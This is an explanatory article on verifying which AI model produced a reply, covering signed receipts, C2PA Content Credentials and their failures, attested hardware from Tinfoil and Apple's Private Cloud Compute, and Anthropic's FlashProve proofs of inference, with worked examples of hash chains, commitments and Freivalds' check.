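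A passed check means that a named key holder vouches for this reply to this request. If the provider runs Heron-mini on its own servers, writes "Heron" in the reply and signs it, the signature is still valid. AEX also can't reveal hidden instructions given to the model. A signed name doesn't fix a set of weights as a model commitment does, so even an honest provider may update the model behind the name. meawoppl proposes a separate signing certificate for each model, but the provider would hold all the keys and could sign with any of them.

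People who favour signatures know this and still think they are worth having. vrypan, another blogger, compares them with software signatures, where users already trust the publisher. meawoppl estimates that a provider could add them in an afternoon. That seems optimistic given how much of AEX deals with streams, rewriting and keys, but the basic tools are decades old and any provider could start now.

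A signature also ties a false claim to the provider that made it. The customer keeps a signed record, so the provider cannot plausibly blame a router for a suspicious reply or accuse the customer of inventing it, unless someone stole the provider's key. If an employee or a court later reveals which model ran in a given week, customers can use their receipts from that week as evidence of any false claim.

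Someone still has to discover that a signed claim is false. Receipts can also help with this, because an auditor who runs a statistical test on 200 signed replies knows whom to hold responsible for the result. Guan suggests combining AEX with such tests. But the tests can still miss some substitutions, so a provider that secretly serves the previous release or a compressed copy might sign false claims for years without anyone noticing. The threat of exposure probably deters a large company with a reputation to lose, but it has much less effect on a reseller that can quickly reopen under another name.

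meawoppl suspects that providers hold back because customers could pass signed answers on to other people, who would then not pay for their own. This is a guess. Providers may equally see little demand, or prefer not to sign a permanent record of their models' mistakes.

Signatures solve most of the problem with almost no overhead when an app's developers trust the provider but not the route between it and the client. Developers need other evidence if they doubt the provider.

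### How Content Credentials work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes the standard for Content Credentials. A Content Credential, or manifest, is a signed record of where a file came from, usually stored inside the file. It consists of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the file, and they must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that ties the manifest to the content. The claim gathers the assertions together, and the signature protects the claim. When someone edits the file with software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest that refers to the old one.

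Before labeling an image, a viewer extracts the manifest, hashes the image and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. It then checks the signature and the signer's certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who owns the key. The authority must be on C2PA's list of trusted authorities, or its own certificate must trace back to one that is. The viewer should also check that the signer's certificate was valid at the time of signing and that nobody has revoked it. Only then should it read the assertions and determine whether to show a label such as "made with AI".

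The trusted list is easy to neglect. The C2PA library documented in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2* distinguishes a "valid" manifest, which is intact, from a "trusted" one, whose certificate also traces back to the list. Anyone can generate a key and sign a manifest that credits an image to a famous camera maker. That manifest would be valid, so a viewer that checked only for validity would show the false credit.

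The standard also lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the signature so that people can later remove private details. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, describe a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro whose location data the signature did not cover. They changed the location, and a C2PA-certified checking tool displayed the false one without a warning.

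### When a signer has to revoke a certificate

In August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found that, in multiple-exposure mode, the camera would also sign pictures it had not taken. He used this to get a genuine Nikon signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the feature, including those of honest photographers.

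Revocation works only if the verifier checks for it. The standard tools could detect the revoked certificate but did not check by default, so the pug image still passed. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested one of Horshack's AI images months later, Adobe's tool still reported the signature as valid. Another certified tool reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

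C2PA made the check optional partly for privacy, since a viewer that queries a certificate authority reveals something about what its user is viewing. It recommends that the signing software fetch the certificate's status when it signs and store the result in the manifest. That protects against keys already known to be bad, but Nikon's certificates were in good standing when the camera signed the pug image. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that viewers download full lists of revoked certificates, which reveals less about what each person views.

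Chat replies are easier to protect than photographs because Lantern checks a reply within seconds of its creation, while a photo may need to remain verifiable for years. The provider can therefore use keys that last only a day, and AEX allows an expiry time in each receipt. If a key is stolen, the provider removes it from its published list, and clients stop accepting it once they refresh their copies. Lantern should fetch the list directly from the provider, because a router could keep serving the old one.

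### How many platforms keep and show the data

Indicator, an online publication, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five social media platforms in 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test from September 2026, with 17 files from ten tools. By then, EU law had begun to require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, though systems already on the market had until early December to comply.

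| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

The two tests used different files, so the table is a poor measure of progress. But Instagram's improvement is probably real, because in September it labelled all five files from the three companies in the March audit.

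In the September test, the four platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61 percent), although 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks. TikTok and YouTube list C2PA data among their detection methods, but neither labelled any of the OpenAI files it received, which contained verifiable credentials. Platforms miss files partly because companies use different marks. Meta's generator records AI origin in another metadata field. According to IPTC, the standards body responsible for that field, several platforms did not read it in March.

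Most platforms also remove the credentials, so later viewers cannot check them. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms, and a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database states that all eight stripped the marker. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, in a description that viewers had to open. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone, except for signals that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could still detect. One such signal, Google's SynthID, is an invisible watermark in the picture itself. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests using such watermarks to point to a stored copy of the lost manifest. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added new credentials to the files it had labelled.

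### Missing evidence and invalid evidence

An invalid credential gives a viewer more information than a missing one. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes a conflict between a file and its signed history as a concrete reason to investigate, while missing credentials leave the origin unresolved. An invalid result may still have an innocent cause. Golaszewski and colleagues show an image from an Arizona government pilot that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

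According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a screenshot, a re-encoding or most uploads will remove a file's Content Credentials manifest, so a missing manifest is not evidence of bad intent. C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against complete removal. If a viewer shows a red warning for invalid credentials and nothing for missing ones, a forger can avoid the warning by deleting the manifest, and the warning will catch careless forgers and honest people with expired certificates.

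How much removing a credential helps a deceiver depends on what the credential would reveal. Removing a "made with AI" label helps someone pass off a generated image as a photograph. But a deceiver who wants a fake to carry a camera maker's signature has to obtain one, as Horshack did. Lantern's "Written by Heron" mark is like the camera maker's signature, because a cheating provider wants its replies to have it. Removing the evidence helps the provider only if Lantern still shows the reply without it.

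Lantern can refuse to show unsigned replies because its provider has agreed to sign every reply. A photo viewer can hardly do the same with pictures, since most have never had a credential. AEX supports refusal with a "required" setting, which requires the service to return an error if it cannot supply a receipt. But the signature does not cover that setting, so a router could delete it and pass on an ordinary unsigned reply. Guan's verifier would classify such a reply as "unattested or out of scope", separately from "tampered". Lantern has to record that it asked for a receipt and withhold replies in either category.

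## Attested hardware: Tinfoil and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A provider that signs its own replies can sign a false model name, because it holds the key. With attestation, the processor holds the key and uses it only to sign a description of the software it has loaded. Tinfoil serves open models from enclaves and uses attestation to show customers which weights it runs. Apple uses attestation mainly to keep users' data private in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that run the more demanding features of Apple Intelligence.

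### How remote attestation works

Suppose Heron is an open model, and Lantern, the nurses' app, buys access to it from Tinfoil. According to Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure*, its client library checks the enclave when it connects, before it sends any prompt. The whole sequence, including what happens on the server beforehand, is:

1. The enclave starts. The processor hashes the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the kernel's settings as they load.
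2. The processor combines these hashes into a measurement, a short value that identifies the loaded software.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and a public key that the enclave has generated.
4. Lantern checks the signature. The chip's certificate must trace back to the chip maker's root certificate, which the library already contains.
5. Lantern compares the measurement with the published value for this release.
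6. Lantern opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server uses the key in the report.

If any of its checks fails, Lantern sends nothing.

Processors differ in how they combine the hashes. A common scheme, used by security chips called trusted platform modules (TPMs), works like the chain that AEX builds for streamed replies:

measurementᵢ = SHA256(measurementᵢ₋₁, hash of component i)

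The machine hashes each component before running it, so a malicious kernel can't erase the record that it was loaded. It also can't load something afterwards to bring the measurement back to the expected value, because nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash.

Tinfoil puts each configuration in a public GitHub repository, where an automated build job produces the enclave image and computes its expected measurement. The job signs this published value and enters it in Sigstore, a public transparency log. Lantern can fetch the log entry and the chip's certificates through Tinfoil's own caching servers. It checks everything against root certificates it already holds, so the servers can withhold material but can't forge it.

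The last step stops the host from presenting a genuine report and then answering from another machine. The private key exists only in the enclave's encrypted memory, so the other machine couldn't complete the connection. An old report is useless for the same reason, unless the enclave that produced it is still running. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* explains that reports can also include a nonce to show they are fresh. Neither measure prevents a host from starting an old release with a known flaw. That release still has a valid log entry, so the client has to refuse outdated releases.

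Most of a model's computation happens on a GPU, outside the processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that private data has to travel between the two chips, and that a GPU's debugging features, such as memory dumps, could expose it. Some NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that addresses both problems, and they sign their own attestations. Tinfoil's enclave checks each GPU's attestation during boot and doesn't start if the check fails. Lantern never receives the GPU's attestation, so it relies on the boot code, which the processor has measured, to check it.

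### How the weights enter the measurement

The processor's launch measurement doesn't cover the model's weights, which load from disk later and can take up hundreds of gigabytes. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes the company's solution, a tool called Modelwrap. It splits the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, and builds the same kind of hash tree that a transparency log uses. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks. Each block of the tree holds 128 hashes, so four levels can reduce the 34 million hashes to one 32-byte root hash.

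The root hash goes into Tinfoil's configuration file, and the hash of that file goes into the kernel's settings, which the processor measures at launch:

weights → root hash → configuration file → kernel settings → measurement

A Linux component called dm-verity then checks each block against the root hash as the enclave reads it. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to detect tampering with their system software.

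Suppose Tinfoil wants to save memory by serving a 4-bit copy of Heron. If it replaces the files on the disk but not the root hash, the first altered block causes a read error and the model doesn't load. If it also updates the root hash, the measurement no longer matches the value for the approved release. The configuration file also specifies the inference server, the program that runs the model, so Tinfoil can't secretly install a version that compresses the weights after loading them.

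Anyone can download an open model, run Modelwrap and check whether the root hash matches. A company that keeps its weights secret can also use the tool. Its users can then confirm that they get the same weights every time, but they have to trust the company about which model those weights belong to.

The tree adds about 0.8 percent to the size of the stored model, as expected with one 32-byte hash for every 4,096 bytes of weights. In Tinfoil's tests, preparing a model took from 5 seconds for 549 megabytes to 13 minutes 25 seconds for 554 gigabytes. Loading from a fast disk took about 80 percent longer with the checks. A model normally loads only once, when the server starts, and a newer Linux release speeds up these reads by roughly 35 percent. After loading, dm-verity does no further work, so it does not slow replies.

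These figures cover only the check on the weights. Encrypting memory and the traffic between processor and GPU also adds time to every request. Lantern itself does little work, since it checks a few signatures per connection.

### Why the reply needs no proof of its own

Once the check passes, Lantern sends the nurse's question and displays whatever comes back. The chip maker's signature shows that a genuine processor loaded this software, and only this software holds the private key, so any text that arrives over the connection came from it unaltered. If the software can load only Heron's committed weights and returns only what Heron generates, "5 ml" is Heron's answer.

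This also protects against dishonest routers. A browser doesn't let a web page inspect the server's key, so in browsers Tinfoil's library encrypts the body of each message to a second key from the attestation. The same method lets a reseller or Lantern's own server relay messages while handling payment and user accounts. That server forwards encrypted text, so it could drop a message but couldn't shorten the prompt or add malicious code to the reply.

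Encryption also makes it harder for a provider to refuse requests until it gets a reply it likes. Tinfoil's operators see only encrypted data, so they can't choose between replies based on their content.

However, Lantern gets no lasting evidence. Both ends of an encrypted connection share the same session keys, so Lantern could have written the transcript itself, and a recording would prove nothing to a court. An enclave could solve this by signing each reply with a key named in its attestation. The signed reply would resemble an AEX receipt, except that the signer would be a known program.

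### What this assumes about the code inside

The argument fails if the software in the enclave does anything other than pass the prompt to Heron and return the reply. For example, it might copy the private key to another machine, or fetch hidden instructions from a database after it starts. An instruction such as "prefer the sponsor's brand" would then affect every reply without changing the measurement. To prevent this, everything that influences the reply has to be part of the measurement or come from the client. An attacker could also exploit a bug to take over the program with a specially crafted request. The measurement would stay the same because it describes the software at launch.

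Somebody therefore has to read the code. Tinfoil publishes the security-critical parts, and outsiders can rebuild the enclave image byte for byte to confirm that the code they read matches the attestation report. But the image contains a cut-down version of Ubuntu Linux with GPU drivers, and there is also the inference server to review. Few people could review all of it, and undiscovered bugs are likely.

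In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) use a small demonstration to show that a client can identify a program without knowing what it does. They wrote two programs that process photographs and entered both in a simulated transparency log. For all 27 test photographs, both programs passed the client's checks and returned identical files, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of derived data, enough to reconstruct its 64 by 64 pixel input almost perfectly.

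The researchers approved both programs themselves and used no Apple servers, so the experiment is not evidence of wrongdoing at Apple or of a flaw in PCC. But it illustrates how an approved program could send every tenth prompt to a cheaper model and still pass the same checks. Someone would have to study the code to find out.

### Whose list the client enforces

In Tinfoil's standard service, Lantern connects to Heron's enclave through a router, which runs in its own enclave. Lantern checks the router's enclave, and the router then checks the enclave that runs the model. The router contains a fixed table that maps each model name to a public repository, and Tinfoil can't change the table without releasing a new router with a new measurement.

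The router accepts whatever measurement belongs to the latest release in that repository. If Tinfoil published a new release of Heron with compressed weights, the router would accept it, and Lantern's check of the router would still pass. A customer or rival could notice the switch in the public record, but nothing would block the reply.

To enforce its own list of measurements, Lantern would have to go beyond the standard check. The router publishes a manifest with each model's release and expected measurement, which Lantern can read over the verified connection. Each reply has a header naming the enclave that produced it. Lantern could look up that enclave in the manifest and withhold the reply if the measurement isn't on its list. This works over a direct connection to the router, but in the browser version the library encrypts only the body of each message, so a server in the middle could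 change the name in the header.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple Intelligence handles simple tasks on the user's device and sends harder ones, such as summarising an email, to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a software release in Apple's public transparency log can read it. The operating system applies this rule automatically, so users don't have to look for a signal or understand one.

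Most of Private Cloud Compute's design is meant to protect privacy. The servers have no remote shell and no general-purpose logging, and they delete each request after answering it. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address from Apple. Apple states that its own staff can't read requests.

The check gives the user much less information about the model. The device's request specifies which model to use, and the servers protect model files against tampering the same way they protect code. A user can therefore infer that the reply came from software Apple approved and model files Apple authorised. The check doesn't show that those files match any weights outsiders have examined. Apple gives researchers a simulated server, but Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* mentions only "demonstration models" for it.

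Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) studied the model in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. Apple offers no general chat interface to PCC, so they reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and disabled a security feature on a Mac to submit their own prompts. They sent more than 40,000 requests. The model scored somewhat lower on a standard knowledge test than Apple had claimed. It appeared to stay the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, despite the announcement of a new model in January. It also behaved differently from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, which the researchers took as a sign that Apple had trained its own model.

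These conclusions rest on the model's answers, so they have the same weaknesses as the audits of commercial services. The researchers had to rely on those answers even though Apple documents PCC in unusual detail. They also point out that outsiders can't rebuild PCC's software from source. Apple publishes the finished programs but only some of the source code, so outsiders have to analyse the rest in compiled form, which is much slower.

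Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of entering it in the log, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. A device could therefore send data to a release that outsiders can't inspect yet.

Apple also controls every part of the check. It writes the software on the device, runs the service and decides which releases enter the log. This protects users well against a hacker or a rogue employee. But if Apple chose to serve a cheaper model, it could approve a release that does so, and every device would accept it. An app like Lantern, whose developer has no ties to the provider, could reject that release.

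### PCC on Google Cloud and similar services

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC beyond its own data centres for the first time. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes new servers at Google Cloud with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. These servers run the most demanding tasks, using models that Apple built with technology from Google's Gemini. Apple still approves all the software and keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

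Attestation on these servers depends on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised, so a key stolen from one vendor would not be enough to forge a report. But Husain and Nguyen note that users now have to trust more companies, firmware and supply chains. A bug in any of the added parts could still expose data.

PCC servers also validate other servers' attestations on behalf of the user's device, according to the revised contents list of Apple's security guide, as copied by the tracking site ConductAtlas. The client then depends on the first server's code to apply the right rules to the next server, as with Tinfoil's router.

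Other companies offer similar services. Google Cloud has a developer library that checks the server, then uses the same encrypted connection for the prompt and the reply. Cohere's *Security Model* describes an encrypted service that shields prompts and replies from the operator of the machines. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for phones. At its first release, Google relied on an outside auditor to validate the design and planned to let outsiders verify more later. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), spent 21 working days on the architecture and 20 on a first review of the cryptography. An audit can go deeper than a client's check, but it covers only the system as it was when audited, whereas attestation identifies the software at every connection.

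The largest chat services may also launch private AI clouds. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will do so by mid-2027. This is one person's forecast. A service built for privacy could also, like PCC, leave users knowing little about the model.

### Trusting the chip maker

AMD could issue a certificate for a key that isn't in any real chip and use that key to sign any measurement, and Lantern would accept the report. A thief with AMD's root key could do the same, and so could a government that forced AMD to cooperate. NVIDIA has similar power over the GPU's part of the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore list as requirements that the hardware's private key never leaks and that the hardware measures software correctly.

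This is still a big improvement on trusting the provider. A chip maker saves no money when someone swaps Heron for a cheaper model, and it would lose a lot of business if customers learned that it had signed false reports.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers undermined attestation on current Intel and AMD processors. This casts doubt on any report from a machine whose owner is suspected of cheating. Intel and AMD responded that they don't design these protections to withstand such physical attacks.

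How much this matters to Lantern depends on who houses the machines. The provider has a reason to cheat, and it could do so alone if the servers were in its own building, but it would need help from a cloud company's staff if it rented them from a large cloud company. Lantern's developer should therefore ask where the enclaves run, because the attestation report alone doesn't show this.

Apple planned for physical attackers from the start. It takes high-resolution images of the components in its own servers before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. PCC prevents the system that distributes requests from sending a particular user's requests to a particular server. Someone who compromised one server could read only a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose. This limits the damage to privacy, but the compromised server could still answer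 its share of requests with a different model.

Proofs of inference need no trusted hardware, though they take far more computing.

### Anthropic's 2025 design

Anthropic explored attested hardware before it released FlashProve. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design meant to protect the weights of Anthropic's Claude models from theft and keep customers' data private. The weights and data stay encrypted except where the servers have to process them.

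Most of the software that runs a large model changes often, so Anthropic proposed to leave it outside the trusted area. A small program called the loader runs in a separate, isolated virtual machine. It decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip), and encrypts the results before returning them. It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which requires several engineers to review the code. A TPM measures the loader's machine as it boots, and a keyserver releases the decryption keys only if the measurement is correct. Anthropic also considered having the loader require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for harmful content, before running the model.

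Some accelerators did not fully support confidential computing, and methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were immature. Anthropic therefore planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. It described the work as early research and did not commit to releasing a product.

The design would do little for a client that wants to know which model answered. It ensures that Claude's weights run only in an approved loader, whereas Lantern would need assurance that the loader runs only the approved weights, which Tinfoil's root hash provides. The keyserver also decides whether to accept the attestation, and the customer's app never checks it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat a check by the customer as optional and acknowledge that, without it, the customer has to trust the model's owner. Anthropic was also exploring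 independent keyservers, where outside organisations would validate the code and hold their own keys. Customers could then rely on those organisations to refuse a key to unapproved software, but still couldn't run a check themselves.

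## FlashProve: a proof that hides the weights

FlashProve lets a provider prove which model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights or relying on a chip maker. Anthropic released it on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and published the code under an open-source licence. In its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic suggests uses ranging from consumer products to checking that developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

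No provider has announced a service that uses FlashProve. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando un* (2026) quotes the researchers as calling it "intermediate progress", and Ticong notes that the code repository is labeled an unmaintained research artifact.

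The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Each token uses about 16 billion of the parameters. Anyone can download the weights, but the proof hides them as it would hide those of a closed model. For the rest of this example, Heron is a closed model of the same kind, and its provider sends Lantern a FlashProve proof with each reply.

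### From floating-point numbers to integers

Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. This makes the result depend on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. On a GPU, the order can change with the low-level code and with the number of requests it handles at once. The same weights and prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores on different days, but a proof needs a function with exactly one right answer, as Solberg points out.

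FlashProve replaces the model with an integer model. It starts from a third party's compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 4 bits per weight. It rewrites the computation in whole numbers, which can be added in any order with the same result, and replaces functions such as the exponential with tables of precomputed values. The proof is about this integer model, so a provider that wants to prove its replies has to serve that model. Song proposes to avoid this by proving replies from ordinary floating-point serving.

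### Committing to the weights

A plain hash would fix Heron's weights, but Lantern couldn't use it to check a calculation without seeing all the weights. FlashProve instead encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code also used on CDs. In the simplest version, the provider treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at many more points than there are weights. For the toy model with weights 3 and 5, the polynomial is 3 + 5x. The table compares its values with those for the cheating provider's weights, 3 and 4.

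| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 3 and 5 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 18 | 23 | 28 | 33 | 38 |
| Weights 3 and 4 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 31 |

Changing this one weight changes seven of the eight encoded values. The provider hashes the encoded values into a tree, as the operator of a transparency log does with its entries, and publishes the result as the model commitment. If the provider later used the weights 3 and 4, it would have to reveal committed values that didn't match them. A check at one random position would detect the swap seven times out of eight, and 30 independent checks would all miss it about once in 10²⁷ attempts.

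Opened values also leak information. The value 8 at x = 1 reveals to Lantern that the two weights add up to 8. Commitments of this type prevent the leak by adding random coefficients to the polynomial. With a random coefficient of 9, the polynomial becomes 3 + 5x + 9x², and its value at x = 1 is 17. Any other pair of weights could produce 17 with a suitable random coefficient, so this value alone reveals nothing about the weights. A second opened value would narrow the possibilities unless the provider added more random coefficients.

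This is why a commitment can be used only a limited number of times. Solberg puts FlashProve's limit at 688,127 batches of proofs. With 24 requests in each batch, one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A provider that proved each request separately would use up a commitment after 688,127 requests, which is less than a day's traffic for a service with a million requests a day. Making a new commitment for Llama 4 Maverick took about 39 minutes. The client downloads a 6.5 MB file for each commitment, though its approved list could hold just a hash of that file.

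Without such masking, a closed model's proofs would soon reveal its weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs from his own system, which lacks zero knowledge, would be enough. According to Infobae, FlashProve still doesn't hide the model's architecture, and the time a provider takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. Anthropic did not address the timing problem in this version. A provider could probably reduce the leak by sending every proof after the same delay.

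### Turning the computation into equations

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, with rounding and table lookups in between. FlashProve turns each step into conditions that the provider's numbers must satisfy. Suppose a multiplication gives 222 and the next step divides by 16 and rounds down. The provider has to supply a quotient and a remainder:

222 = 16·13 + 14, with 0 ≤ 14 < 16

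Without the limit on the remainder, the provider could write 222 = 16·12 + 30 and pass off 12 as the answer. For a table lookup, the provider shows that the input and output appear together in a table that everyone agreed on beforehand. The provider shows that a token was the model's top choice by showing that no other token scored higher.

The arithmetic is done in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Any larger result wraps around to its remainder after division by p. Finite fields keep numbers small and preserve the useful facts about polynomials. For example, two different straight lines still meet at one point at most.

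Working in a finite field also creates a way to cheat. If p were 101, the number 222 would wrap around to 20, and a provider could substitute one for the other without breaking any equation. To prevent this, the field has to be larger than any number the honest computation can produce. Solberg calculates that a single sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 2²⁹. FlashProve uses a field called Goldilocks, whose prime, 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1, is far larger than that.

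### Why a random check catches a wrong product

Redoing each multiplication to check it would take as much work as running the model. Freivalds' algorithm, a classic shortcut, uses random numbers instead. In the table's small example, A contains two numbers for each of two tokens, B contains four weights, and C is their product.

| | Input A | Weights B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 26, 10 |
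| Row 2 | 1, 3 | 5, 2 | 18, 7 |

The first entry of C is 2·3 + 4·5 = 26, as in the toy model. Suppose a cheating provider reports the second column of C as 11 and 6 instead of 10 and 7. Adding up the column wouldn't reveal the errors, because both versions come to 17.

The checker picks a random number for each row, say 3 and 8, multiplies the rows by these numbers and adds the results. For A, this gives 3·(2, 4) + 8·(1, 3) = (14, 36). The checker then compares two short calculations:

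(14, 36) × B = (222, 86)

3·(26, 11) + 8·(18, 6) = (222, 81)

The second entries differ, so the checker rejects the product. The true C would have given (222, 86) both times. The provider's errors of +1 and −1 cancel only if the two random numbers are equal. In a field with 101 elements, the chance of that is 1 in 101, and in the Goldilocks field it is about 1 in 18 billion billion.

The check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 6,000-by-6,000 matrices in the usual way takes 216 billion multiplications. The check takes 108 million, 2,000 times fewer.

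Lantern can't run this exact check on Heron, because it has neither the weights in B nor the intermediate results in A and C. FlashProve uses an interactive oracle proof, which applies the same idea to hidden values. The provider commits to the weights and its intermediate results. Random multipliers then combine a huge number of equations into a few, much as 3 and 8 combined the rows. If any original equation is false, at least one combined equation is almost certainly false too. The provider proves the combined equations and opens a few random positions in its committed lists.

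### How a hash replaces the conversation

The random numbers have to come after the provider has fixed its results. If the provider had known in advance that the checker would use 3 and 8, it could have added 8 to the first entry of the column and subtracted 3 from the second. The column would then be 18 and 4, and the check would still pass because 3·18 + 8·4 is also 86.

Lantern could send the random numbers itself, one round at a time, but each reply would then require a long exchange with the provider. The exchange also wouldn't convince anyone else, since Lantern and the provider could have agreed on the numbers beforehand. A standard method called the Fiat–Shamir transformation computes them from a hash:

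random numbers = hash(statement, everything the provider has committed to so far)

If the provider changes any committed value, it gets different random numbers, so it can't adjust its errors to fit them. It can still retry in private until its errors happen to pass the check, which would take only about a hundred attempts with a field of 101 elements. Real systems therefore have to make each attempt so unlikely to succeed that no realistic amount of computing would be enough. They also have to include every relevant value in the hash, because the provider can choose any missing value after seeing the random numbers, as with 18 and 4.

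The result is a single file that anyone can check against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. Lantern could show it to a court or an auditor, which it couldn't do with text from Tinfoil's encrypted connection. UA.News describes another use, in which a software developer proves that an advanced cybersecurity model checked the developer's code for vulnerabilities. The present version would be of little help there, because it handles at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 100 lines of code, and a developer could keep rewording the question until the model gave a favourable answer.

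### How long the user waits

Anthropic's main benchmark uses one H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA, and batches of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each. Solberg reports that a batch takes 223 seconds, at about 110 tokens per second. For a single request, *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a competing system, cites 58.8 seconds to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt. The table adds the time to download the proof at 50 megabits per second and to check it on one processor thread.

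| Step | Request proved alone | Request in a batch of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the proof | 59 s | 223 s |
| Downloading 18.8 MB | 3 s | 3 s |
| Verifying | 21 s | 21 s |
| Total | 83 s | 247 s |

If Lantern holds Heron's answer until the check finishes, the nurse waits well over a minute at best and about four minutes in a batch. These waits start only when the reply is complete, and a batched request may also have to wait for 23 others to arrive.

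The provider has a strong reason to use batches anyway, because each request in a full batch takes 9.3 seconds of GPU time, about a sixth of what it takes alone. Much of the saving probably comes from using one pass through the weights for the whole batch. At 4 bits each, 400 billion weights fill about 200 GB, more than the GPU's 80 GB of memory, so the prover (the program that generates the proof) loads them one part at a time. The prover also needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

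Even if proofs took no time to generate, the nurse would still wait about 24 seconds for the download and the check. Using 24 threads instead of one reduces the checking time only from 21 seconds to 17, so an ordinary laptop with a fast core should take about as long as a large workstation.

### What the provider pays

Help Net Security reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving across the benchmark runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The baseline was vLLM, a popular program for running models, on eight H100s. Ticong specifies that the measurements cover prompt processing, in which a model reads all the tokens together. Generating a reply is slower because the tokens come one after another, so the ratio would probably be lower for a request that is mostly generated text.

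At an assumed price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour, a proof costs about 0.8 cents in a full batch and 4.9 cents when generated alone. That is a lot for casual chat, where processing 1,000 tokens usually costs far less than a cent, but it would be minor for a legal opinion. A provider that proved one request in a thousand would add 7 to 9 percent to its GPU time.

According to Infobae, Anthropic's report states that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve needs about nine seconds, which makes it more than 5,000 times faster. The real improvement may be smaller if VerInf ran on weaker hardware, and FlashProve reaches this speed only with full batches. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model, but outsiders can't confirm this because it hasn't published its code.

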